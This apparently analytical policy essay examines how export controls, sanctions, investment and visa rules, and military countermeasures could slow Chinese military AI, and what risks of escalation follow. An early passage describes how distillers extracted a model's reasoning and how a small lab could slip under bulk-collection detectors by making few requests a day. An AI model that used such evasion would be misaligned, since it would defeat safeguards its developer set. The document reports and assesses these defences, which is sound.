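In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99 percent. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the methods. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history, which had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning. A two-stage detector looks for bulk collection. Suspected distillers face lower limits, bans, and charges even for requests that return nothing useful.

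The best evidence that safeguards against distillation slow Chinese companies comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter. This is one anonymous source's account of one model, and Zhipu still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month.

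The safeguards also have drawbacks. The detector's false-positive rate is reportedly below 0.1 percent, but if that refers to accounts, it could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers. Distillers may also move to a less protected American company, which is why Anthropic wants its competitors to adopt similar defences.

Detectors that look for bulk collection are less likely to catch a small military laboratory. The Chinese team that used Claude to generate training examples for monitoring social media didn't need millions of examples. A laboratory that wanted 5,000 could collect 50 a day from one account and finish in 100 days. The safeguards therefore affect the PLA mainly by delaying the commercial models it downloads.

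### A licence can't retrieve a file

Open-weight models are even harder to withhold. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was meant to help with intelligence work and answer questions for commanders.

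Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. But Meta couldn't enforce the licence against the PLA, because it can't switch off a copy of the model on somebody else's computer. The research shows that a small team could give a foreign model some military knowledge without the developer's help, though it doesn't show that any unit used ChatBIT.

American export controls generally don't cover information that anyone can freely obtain. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones. A new control could stop future releases of open models but couldn't recall those already released.

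Closing American models would also achieve less now than it would have in 2023, because the PLA can use DeepSeek and Qwen instead. Universities and small companies outside China would lose useful tools, and some would switch to Chinese models. The joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China found that American firms were already adopting those models, partly because no American open-weight model was competitive on price and performance. Withholding an open model makes sense mainly when it can do something militarily useful that Chinese models can't.

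### Naming the customer

The United States has three main ways to single out Chinese organisations with military ties.

| Measure | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to send a listed organisation items covered by US export law | Someone has to identify the organisation first |
| Military end-user rule | Suppliers need a licence for certain items if they know, or should know, that the buyer is military or supports military work | Buyers can hide who they are |
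| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Keeps listed companies out of US defence contracts | It doesn't ban exports to them |

The Commerce Department runs the first two. It broadened the military end-user rule in 2020 and began naming some of the organisations the rule covers. The rule also applies to military buyers it hasn't named, which should help with new companies, but this depends on suppliers noticing when, for example, a trading firm in Shenzhen is buying for the PLA.

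The Entity List has a mixed record. Washington added iFlytek in 2019. The company later gave up its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, but McFaul and colleagues report that the new owners' ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital still won more contracts than any other nontraditional vendor in CSET's study. Zhipu is also on the list, yet according to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report, the US standards agency NIST identified a Zhipu model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

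Both companies might have done better without being listed, so these cases don't prove that listing had no effect. But listing limits what a company can buy from American suppliers, and it doesn't stop the company from selling to the PLA. A Chinese software firm may be able to download most of what it needs from America or find it already installed in a Chinese server.

Young vendors are especially hard to sanction before they deliver. Of the nontraditional vendors that McFaul and colleagues studied, most were under no US sanctions, and 73 were founded from 2015 to 2017. Suppose a new company wins a six-month contract in March and delivers in September. An analyst finds the award notice the following spring, and officials take another six months to check the company and list it. By then the PLA has had the software for about a year, and the owner can register another company.

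The Pentagon's June 2026 update expanded its list from roughly 130 names to 188, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026). CSET's two-year study included 1,560 contract winners. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon's list covers every industry and many of CSET's winners may do no business in the United States, but it shows how far a list of names can fall behind the number of contract winners.

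The June update to the Pentagon's 1260H list added Alibaba, Baidu and the robot maker Unitree. The Pentagon said it named Alibaba because of the company's affiliation with China's industry and technology ministry. That is weak evidence of military work, since the ministry oversees the whole technology industry. PLA requests for Alibaba's Qwen models are more specific evidence, although they don't show that Alibaba helped the PLA. Alibaba denies being a military company or taking part in military-civil fusion, and it sued to get off the list, according to Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). In October a federal judge temporarily blocked a related ban on Pentagon business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026).

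Being on the Pentagon's blacklist brings no direct sanctions, but from 2027 the Pentagon also expects to restrict purchases of listed companies' products through other suppliers, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026). *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that listed companies fear damage to their reputations and tougher sanctions later. This could deter a company with many foreign customers from working for the PLA, but it won't deter a small drone-software firm whose only large customer is the PLA. The deterrent also weakens if Washington lists companies for their ties to a civilian ministry, because those companies can't get off the list by turning down military work.

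In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), USCC asked Congress to replace the "presumption of denial" with a "policy of denial" for some licences to supply technology to companies on the Entity List. Officials now refuse these licences by default but can make exceptions, and the change would remove most of that freedom. Because it would cover only listed companies, it would not affect suppliers that nobody has identified.

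### American money

Foreign investors can give a young AI company money, advice, introductions to customers and help with hiring. CSET counted 401 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021 that involved American investors, about 17 percent of the total. Most of those companies had no known military work, but military-civil fusion makes it hard to be sure that none would later sell to the PLA.

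The United States began to restrict these investments with an executive order in 2023, and detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The rules ban American investment in Chinese AI systems designed for military use, and in any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors must notify the Treasury about some smaller systems, including those trained with more than 10²³ operations. The model in the earlier chip calculation took 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so an American could invest in its developer but would have to notify the Treasury.

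Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 and expanded it. On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed new rules that would ban American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The ban would cover the example model's developer, whatever the model's size. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions unusually broad for an administration that has often been relaxed about technology controls.

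The proposal isn't final, and comments are due by 7 December (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026). It would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial ones, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). An American pension fund could therefore still own shares in a large Chinese technology company, even though a venture capitalist couldn't back a new one.

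Craig Singleton, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology as surely as technology transfer can. He may be right about start-ups that nobody in China wants to fund. But leading Chinese AI developers already get money from state funds and state-owned shareholders, and Beijing can replace American dollars more easily than American chips. An experienced investor's advice is harder to replace than money, but it is more likely to help a company find customers than to help a theatre command connect its sensors.

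The PLA's small AI contracts don't depend on Silicon Valley either. A broad investment ban would probably slow some Chinese companies a little, but American investors would lose returns and Americans would know less about what those companies are doing. The ban would hardly affect the scaling of military AI, which needs a PLA budget and somebody in charge.

### Students and joint papers

In June 2026 the House Select Committee on China heard contrasting views on how to protect research. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified that China's campaign to steal secrets combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Yang and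 others accepted that Beijing's efforts to obtain secrets were a real problem, but argued that broad suspicion of students and researchers of Chinese descent undermines American security.

Shedd is right that a government can use all four methods together, but they need different remedies. Theft is a crime, whereas most joint research is legal and benefits both sides.

Broad visa restrictions can turn away many students who would have stayed in the United States. A presidential proclamation in May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, and the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it by that September. But CSET has found that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in 2017.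 If the same share applied to 1,000 rejected students, the United States would lose about 900 future residents to keep 100 from taking their training home. Students from defence-linked universities may return more often, so the actual ratio could be more favourable. Revoking the visa of someone who has already finished their training is worse, because it sends that training to China.

Refusing a visa is much easier to justify when the applicant is a PLA officer, or a researcher whose military university is paying for the degree and expects them back. These applicants will almost certainly return to China, and the United States loses little by refusing them.

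Suspicion can drive people away even without a visa ban. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, was meant to fight economic espionage but also led to prosecutions of academics over undisclosed ties to China. Several cases collapsed, including one against MIT professor Gang Chen. In a later survey of about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent in the United States, 72 percent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving. The most worried people may have been the most likely to answer. Even so, a policy that pushes experienced scientists towards Chinese universities helps ease the PLA's shortage of talent.

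Universities also have trouble telling which partners do military work. McFaul and colleagues looked up the 51 PLA suppliers in their study that were universities in an Australian think tank's ratings of Chinese universities' defence ties. The think tank rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and eight weren't in its database. A rule against working with the 29 would have missed the other 43 percent. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five AI-related contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. Beijing University of Technology, which wasn't rated, won one for prototype swarm navigation hardware.

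Judging projects as well as universities would work better than judging universities alone. Research on how drones navigate without a satellite signal deserves more scrutiny than research on crop disease, even if the drone project's partner university has the better rating. McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket limits could disrupt productive partnerships and weaken American science, and that a country imposing limits alone could isolate its own researchers.

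After a House committee criticised American universities' research partnerships with Chinese ones in 2024, the University of Michigan ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua. Research they had already published remained available. PLA engineers, like anyone else, can read the 2017 paper in which Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ending a partnership withholds what doesn't get into papers, such as unfinished code, failed experiments and the habits people learn by working together. That may slow a Chinese laboratory, but its American partner also loses these benefits.

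### Secrets, and people who know how to fight

Stopping theft has fewer drawbacks. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding had copied the files while secretly working with technology companies in China. Google could have made this harder by limiting who can copy such files and checking unusual transfers, whatever the employee's ancestry. But these secrets would mainly have helped someone build a large computing centre, and a PLA headquarters couldn't have learned from them how to combine reports from three services.

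Foreign military professionals could be more useful for that. In October 2022 the British government warned that up to 30 of its former military pilots had gone to train PLA personnel, attracted by large salaries. In June 2023 the US government added a South African flight school to the Entity List, partly for providing Western and NATO training to Chinese military pilots.

These pilots have knowledge that Chinese exercises and simulators lack, such as how Western crews share information and what they do when a plan fails. They weren't hired to build AI, but an engineer could use that knowledge to write a more realistic simulated opponent. Specialists who have tested military AI, managed data links or run a targeting system in a real war could teach the PLA even more about integration.

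Governments can restrict this work because they know who held these jobs and can require former personnel to get permission before training a foreign military. The restriction would burden only a small group of people, and ordinary students and scientists could carry on as before. The main limitations are that the knowledge becomes outdated and that the PLA keeps what it has already learned from these pilots.

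## Can rival forces make Chinese military AI less useful?

Rival forces can probably make some Chinese AI less useful, mainly software that looks for moving targets and systems that depend on a network. Most of the effect would come in a war, and part of it would fade as the PLA adapted. Unlike export controls, this approach doesn't require keeping anything out of China.

### Making a rival's weaknesses expensive

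Strategists use the term competitive strategy for a country's choice of forces and conduct that make its rival's weaknesses more harmful to the rival. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman 2014) describes a narrower version, cost imposition, in which a country's peacetime choices lead a rival to take on a greater burden than the country bears itself. Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, thinks this can work if the country correctly predicts the rival's response and accurately assesses its own burden.

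The idea goes back to Andrew Marshall, who argued in a 1972 report for RAND that the United States faced a prolonged arms competition with the Soviet Union. The Pentagon began to look for areas where it had a clear lead it could build on. In the 1980s it set up a Competitive Strategies Office to do this systematically, with mixed results. David Andre, who reviewed the effort, found no decision by the secretary of defence that related directly to the long-term competition.

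Supporters often point to the contest between American bombers and Soviet air defences. The United States kept buying bombers that could fly deep into Soviet territory. The Soviet Union, with a 12,000-mile border to guard, fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems and at least 15 major types of aircraft. Three authors at CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, argue that the B-1 bomber forced the Soviet military to invest in air defence at the expense of offensive weapons.

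Ekman doubts that the spending was so one-sided. One American estimate put Soviet spending on surface-to-air missiles at $120 billion, but the American bombers and their tankers cost about $128 billion in 1987 dollars, not counting crews, bases and upgrades. The comparison isn't fair, because the Soviet figure leaves out fighters, radars and guns, but it does show how easily a country can overlook its own spending when it tries to make a rival spend more.

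It is also hard to show that the bombers caused the Soviet spending. The Soviet air defence command was powerful and might have got the money anyway. Marshall himself thought the German invasion of 1941 had left Soviet leaders inclined to spend heavily on air defence. That inclination made bombers an attractive way to exploit it, but it also suggests the Soviets would have bought many of the missiles without the B-1.

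CSBA isn't a neutral judge of this history. It reportedly got about 40 percent of its budget from Marshall's office at the Pentagon, according to *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014), a hostile review of a Marshall biography. The review also accuses Marshall of inconsistency because he first argued that internal politics drove Soviet behaviour and later that "every action creates a reaction". A strategy of provoking expensive reactions works only if the second claim is true. Historians also dispute another supposed success, Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) draws on Soviet documents and finds that the plan worried Moscow but was not decisive in advancing arms control talks.

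### What a fleet can do to a model

In AI, competitive strategy mostly means changing what Chinese software has to recognise. Models do badly on data unlike the data they learned from, so a navy can make a Chinese data archive less useful by changing its routines and the appearance of its ships. If it does this once a year, and the PLA needs four months to collect new pictures, retrain its model and test it, the model is out of date for a third of the year. If better AI tools cut that to one month, the model is out of date for only a twelfth of the year.

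Every change a fleet makes to its behaviour in peacetime also gives the PLA new training examples, so constant variation may help train a model that copes well with variety. Navies therefore have reason to save some changes for a war, although their crews will then have practised them less.

Decoys make a model's correct detections less useful. Suppose 10 warships sail with 30 decoys, and a model identifies 90 percent of the warships and 40 percent of the decoys as warships. It flags 21 contacts, of which 9 are warships and 12 are decoys. The PLA then has to strike all 21 to hit the 9 warships, or spend time checking each contact while the ships keep moving.

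Dispersed and varied forces create a similar problem. A model that has to recognise 10 types of vessel in 6 kinds of weather faces 60 combinations. With 20 types, 3 possible appearances for each and the same 6 kinds of weather, it faces 360. A good model can generalise, so it wouldn't need examples of every combination, but it would still need testing on many of them. Dispersal also creates problems for the side that does it. Ekman notes that few airfields near China have the runways, fuel and munitions that dispersed American fighters would need.

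Attacks on networks would leave the model intact but cut it off from its sensors or from the headquarters that uses its output. They would hurt a command system in Beijing much more than a missile that uses its own processor to recognise ships.

An attacker might also make commanders doubt their software without tampering with it. Suppose a commander's staff picks the right option 70 percent of the time and the software does so 90 percent of the time. If rumours of corrupted data lead the commander to ignore the software in half of all cases, the success rate falls from 90 to 80 percent.

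Doubt and deception can undermine each other. A decoy works only if the PLA believes what its sensors report, and an officer who distrusts the sensors may look again and notice the decoy. An opponent that mainly wants to cause delay might accept this, but it can't count on getting the full benefit of both.

| Approach | In peacetime | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and concealment | Navies can buy them and practise, but visible use gives the PLA examples | They waste missiles and time until the PLA learns to recognise them |
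| Changed routines | Old data loses value, but the PLA collects new data | They work best if the PLA has never seen them |
| Dispersed, varied forces | The PLA has to collect more data and buy more sensors | The PLA has more targets to find at once |
| Attacks on networks | Mostly preparation, because a real attack could start a war | They separate software from sensors and weapons |
| Doubt about data | It may simply prompt the PLA to check its data | Commanders may hesitate or ignore good advice |

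Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in deception, resilience and counter-sensing, which means making forces harder for sensors to find or identify. The advice is sensible because China's lack of combat data hinders ship recognition less than most military AI. Without deception by rival forces, ship recognition could become one of the PLA's stronger uses of AI.

### What foreign sailors and pilots have noticed

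Outsiders need to know which weaknesses are real before they choose which to exploit. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study published in November, looked for them partly through interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with the PLA. The title is a Chinese term for what decades without a war do to an army.

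The study concludes that sharing command between commanders and political commissars could cause confusion in combat and limit initiative. It says the PLA's standing joint commands have improved cooperation between the services, but that joint operations would probably remain difficult in a major war because habits and culture change more slowly than formal structures. It also describes submarine and anti-submarine warfare as an Achilles' heel, and reports widespread corruption and weak logistics far from China.

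Jones and colleagues think the PLA could face serious trouble with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding, striking and assessing targets that nobody planned for in advance. Of their findings, this one matters most for AI. Observers interviewed for the study said the Chinese air force was far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones, according to Ma (2026), in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. Ma also reports that Chinese studies have criticised heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style".

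The PLA is poor at dynamic targeting, and an obvious way to improve is to use AI that tracks a moving ship and quickly matches it with a weapon. Rival forces could make this weakness harder to fix by using decoys and changing their routines, which is more promising than trying to disrupt something the PLA does well.

The interviews are valuable because the interviewees have watched Chinese crews at work. But they saw peacetime encounters, in which a crew may hide its best tactics, and they couldn't see inside a theatre headquarters. Most also wanted to remain anonymous. Jones and colleagues concentrate on weaknesses to balance a literature that they think concentrates on strengths. They acknowledge that every military, including America's, would struggle in a war between major powers.

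Their proposals for exploiting the weaknesses include attacking PLA networks in wartime with cyber operations, jamming and long-range weapons. The aim would be to create uncertainty and set commanders against commissars, headquarters against units and services against one another. They also want the United States and its allies to build large numbers of fairly cheap underwater drones. 吳 (2026), in *美智庫細數中國6大軟肋*, published by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, also lists proposals to widen the area of competition, so that China has more to consider before starting a war, and to use information operations to create internal mistrust.

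The underwater drones look like the best of these ideas. They exploit an area where Chinese sensors are weak and data is scarce, and their makers can start work now. The effect of mistrust is harder to predict. A commissar who suspects a commander might delay a strike, but Beijing might also respond by taking the decision from both. That would slow a brigade in a long campaign, but it would make little difference to missiles that Beijing had already planned to fire.

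### Overloading Beijing

*System Overload* (Wuthnow, 2020), an earlier study from the US National Defense University, focuses on top leaders. Wuthnow argues that the PLA has trouble handling several problems at once because its services bargain over priorities, its command arrangements for operations across several theatres are convoluted, and its officers spend most of their careers in one region. Washington could exploit this weakness before and during a war over Taiwan.

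In peacetime, the aim would be to draw Chinese attention and money away from Taiwan. The United States could strengthen its defence ties with India, South Korea and Southeast Asian countries, and move its own forces around the region less predictably. Wuthnow wrote about the PLA as a whole, but the argument extends to AI, because engineers who are labelling pictures of mountain roads for a possible war with India have less time to label pictures of ships near Taiwan.

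In a war, the aim would be to buy time for American forces to arrive, not to make Beijing give up. Options include attacking command and logistics networks, striking from several directions and blockading China's energy imports far from its coast. Another option, which bears directly on AI, is to create enough doubt about whether information is authentic that units hesitate to act on it. Wuthnow also suggests that evidence of failing systems could lead Xi to wonder what else the PLA had hidden and to delay operations pending an investigation. This is plausible because the PLA knows its units fake results.

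Bickers, a British colonel, points out in *Understanding the Vulnerabilities in China's New Joint Force* (2021) that in a war the Central Military Commission would coordinate the theatres and directly command missiles, overseas operations, and space and cyber forces. The purges have since left the commission with two members, so this bottleneck may now be worse.

AI decision support could help a small staff sort hundreds of reports, but if only two or three people may approve an operation, it mostly lengthens the queue of decisions waiting for them.

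Wuthnow acknowledges that the strategy has limits. The PLA has probably built backup networks, and its logistics staff may find low-tech ways round a cyberattack. Feints elsewhere along China's borders would probably achieve little, because Chinese planners expect them and designed the theatre commands partly to deal with them. Bickers goes further and recommends provoking several crises at once, including disorder inside China. Wuthnow opposes arming Chinese dissidents or encouraging neighbours to escalate their disputes. Wuthnow has the better case, because a strategy meant to keep China from attacking Taiwan shouldn't make Chinese leaders more desperate.

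### How long would it work?

Decoys tend to become less effective with use, because each time a missile hits one, the PLA gets a picture of it and a reliable label for retraining its model. If retraining cut the share of decoys that fool the model from 40 percent to 10 percent, the model would correctly identify 9 warships and mistake only 3 decoys for warships. Decoys might still work in a two-week war, but in a year-long one each side would have to keep inventing new tricks, and the side that learned faster would have the advantage.

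The PLA also studies deception as both attacker and target. Fedasiuk's *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* says PLA officers called data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of America's plan to connect its forces. In CSET's study of 2020 purchases, which Fedasiuk co-wrote, none of the AI-related contracts was for resilient networks or secure datasets. Probasco and colleagues found requests from 2023 and 2024 for software to detect hidden backdoors, lure intruders into fake systems and trace attacks to their source. The two collections differ too much to prove a change of policy, and classified work may have started earlier. But anyone planning to corrupt Chinese data should assume that the PLA is looking for such attempts.

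Foreign wars give the PLA more to learn from. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how the PLA turns lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, purchases and changes to its forces. Russia and Ukraine constantly jam and deceive each other's drones, so China can watch countermeasures fail without losses of its own.

Pressure can also prompt the reforms it was meant to prevent. Wuthnow warns that highly publicised improvements in American defence ties with Taiwan would help the Eastern Theatre Command argue for money and push the PLA to concentrate on a single war. Quieter sales of sea mines and coastal missiles would still make an invasion harder. Similarly, a public demonstration of a decoy that fools Chinese satellites might reassure allies, but it would also help a Chinese laboratory make the case for funding to defeat it.

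*The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military* (Shugart, 2026) gives examples of how seriously the PLA prepares. It has hardened dozens of air bases, modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles and rapidly expanded its missile forces. Hardening the bases used money that could have gone to missiles, which supporters of cost imposition could count as a success. But it also made China's aircraft harder to destroy on the ground, and China has still bought plenty of missiles. As with the Soviet air defences, nobody can say how much of this China would have built without pressure from its rivals.

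Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an attack on trust was working. A commander who ignores an AI recommendation may suspect tampering, dislike the software or have better information. Evidence is also getting harder to find. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, explains that Chinese rules issued in February 2025 tightened controls on military information online, and that authoritative texts on how the PLA plans to fight are becoming scarce or outdated. Intelligence agencies may know more, but even they could mistake silence on a network for confusion when the PLA had only switched networks.

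An opponent can more easily test its own countermeasures. It can train a detection model on public images, test its ships and decoys against it, and measure how quickly retraining restores the model's accuracy. These tests wouldn't show what the PLA's best model could do, but a decoy that can't fool an ordinary commercial detector probably isn't worth buying.

### Does faster American adoption slow China down?

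American forces could also compete by adopting AI sooner. This might raise China's barriers, but only indirectly, if AI helped American forces change their tactics faster than the PLA could retrain its models.

Competition has spurred the PLA before, but American pressure seems to have produced new weapons sooner than changes in how its forces work together. Bickers traces the PLA's plan for a joint force built around information technology to watching American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Wuthnow describes how the PLA learned from the 1995–96 Taiwan crisis, when Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, that it needed to be able to counter American intervention. China then developed submarines, bombers and long-range anti-ship missiles for that purpose. But it didn't begin its major reorganisation for joint warfare until about 25 years after the Gulf War, and Jones and colleagues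 still find its joint operations weak.

A faster American programme would probably lead China to buy more military AI, but would do less to help it integrate what it bought. Fedasiuk notes that a Chinese AI system reportedly beat a top PLA pilot in a simulated dogfight months after the US military had reached the same milestone. A good laboratory can copy a demonstration like that, but it can't settle the fights over authority that come with getting three services to share data. American progress may not add much pressure anyway, since the PLA is already motivated by Taiwan and its 2027 goals.

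Moving fast has drawbacks for the leader too. When Britain introduced the battleship *Dreadnought* in the early 20th century, rival navies had to change their plans, and Germany had to alter the Kiel Canal to fit the larger ships. Britain gained an advantage that Ekman thinks lasted at least 20 years. But its reforms made 150 of its own ships obsolete, and one assessment that Ekman cites found that Britain and Germany devoted about equal resources to modernising their navies. AI is much easier to copy than a battleship when a rival can download a good model, so an American lead might not last as long.

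The United States has good reasons to adopt useful AI even if this does nothing to slow China. But every American system that depends on shared data gives Chinese hackers and jammers another target, so an American advantage would depend on how well those systems work when the PLA is trying to deceive them.

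## Could raising the barriers backfire?

Raising the barriers could backfire because some of them also prevent accidents. If an officer has to approve every strike, a missile brigade fires more slowly, but the officer also has a chance to notice that the target is a civilian ferry.

| Barrier | Effect on Chinese capability | Effect on the risk of error or escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute | Lowers it, mainly through weaker commercial models | Small, unless the PLA saves chips by running fewer simulated tests |
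| Demanding tests | Delay fielding, but the systems that pass work better | Lower it |
| Human approval | Slows each decision | Lowers it, if the officer has time and a second source of information |
| Poor data | Lowers accuracy | Raises it if the PLA fields the system anyway |
| Weak testing | Can speed up fielding, at the cost of reliability | Raises it |
| Fragile networks | Break kill chains | Can raise it, because Beijing may lose contact with its own units |
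| False reporting | Hides faults that engineers could fix | Raises it, because leaders may overrate their forces |

Poor data and weak testing are the barriers that could backfire. They make Chinese military AI worse, but this helps Taiwan only if the PLA responds by not deploying the software.

Whether raising the barriers backfires depends a lot on what Beijing believes about its own systems. Leaders who know that their targeting software fails 30 percent of the time have one more reason to put off a war. In the earlier example, false reporting led Beijing to think that such a system worked 91 percent of the time. Those leaders would be too confident in the software to see it as a reason for delay, and its failures would still cause accidents.

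### How pressure could cause an accident

Suppose a targeting system needs 12 months of development and 6 of testing, and a commander has promised it in 18 months. A chip shortage then adds 4 months to development. If nobody moves the deadline, only 2 months remain for testing, so the shortage cuts testing time by two-thirds without delaying the system.

No public evidence shows that the PLA has cut tests because of foreign restrictions, and its 2027 goals would put pressure on engineers even without those restrictions. But Chinese scholars worry about haste. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, argues that each side fears falling behind and speeds up in response, so both could "win the race but lose security". Qi teaches at Peking University, a civilian institution.

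Misread warnings are a second danger. Suppose a warning system gives ten false alarms a year and would always detect a real attack. If the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year, an alarm has about one chance in 1,000 of being real. In a crisis, when leaders put the chance of an attack at 10 percent in a single week, the same alarm has about one chance in three of being real. If a badly trained model gave 100 false alarms a year, officers would get about two a week during that crisis and would have to judge every one correctly.

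In September 1983, Soviet software misread sunlight reflected off clouds as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. American officials think China is now building the ability to launch nuclear missiles on warning, before incoming ones land. Having an officer check the warning, as Petrov did, would slow such a launch, and nobody should want to remove that barrier.

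Countries may also fight early because they expect to be weaker later. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after losing its American oil, partly because its navy would run short of fuel if it waited. The parallel with chips is weak, because servers keep running after deliveries stop. China also expects its own factories to improve, so waiting looks better to Beijing than it did to Tokyo. The risk of an early attack would be more realistic if Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI was about to give Washington a lasting military advantage. Qi describes a nuclear version, in which better AI surveillance makes the weaker side doubt that its missiles would survive a first strike, so it has to choose whether to "use it or lose it".

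Interference with Chinese networks is also easy to misread. The Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, and its DF-26 can carry either kind of warhead. An American attack meant to stop the force from finding ships could look like an attempt to cut Beijing off from its nuclear weapons. Even in peacetime, Chinese technicians who find foreign code in a command network can't easily tell whether it is meant for spying or for preparing an attack. Decoys carry much less of this risk because they are deployed beside the ships they protect and don't require tampering with anything in China.

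### What PLA authors leave out

Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications paid little attention to escalation, AI acting outside human control, political instability or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They couldn't tell why. PLA researchers may be uninterested in these risks, may not appreciate them, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilians.

The choice of journals probably explains part of the gap. Many of the 16 are engineering journals, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, and someone writing about how to recognise radar signals has little reason to discuss how wars start. Bresnick's older collection, which focused on future warfare, included many authors who feared that AI could start or escalate a war.

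PLA authors raise some of these dangers, especially when the United States is the cause. Wang and colleagues cite researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who warned that AI weapons could start an arms race and make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad. When Google loosened its limits on military AI, a PLA social media account accused the United States of risking "opening Pandora's box". Neither example shows the PLA asking how its own systems might start a war.

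Civilian experts are more direct. Qi warns that AI could leave less time for decisions, mislead commanders through opaque algorithms and bad data, and turn an isolated incident into a larger fight. But Qi was writing for foreign readers, and nobody outside China knows how much such arguments influence the people who design command systems. Wang and colleagues suggest discussing the neglected subjects through unofficial channels, which would be useful whichever explanation is right.

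### Pledges without procedures

The stated policies of the US and Chinese governments already agree on a good deal. Qi notes that a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while Beijing calls for military AI to stay under human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was short and included no way to verify compliance, but it covered the decision in which a mistake would do the most harm.

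Wider diplomacy has gone less well. Both countries endorsed a call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, China declined to endorse the blueprint, and neither country signed the declaration in Spain in February 2026.

Unofficial talks have lasted longer. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Sisson wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* as one of the dialogue's American participants. Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua, replied under the same title, agreeing that both countries had a special responsibility to keep military AI from harming civilians but warning that rivalry was hindering genuine dialogue.

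Official talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both sides also endorsed "strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their accounts and concluded that they meant different things by it.

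In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip controls. Within a week, both governments announced a channel in nearly identical words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

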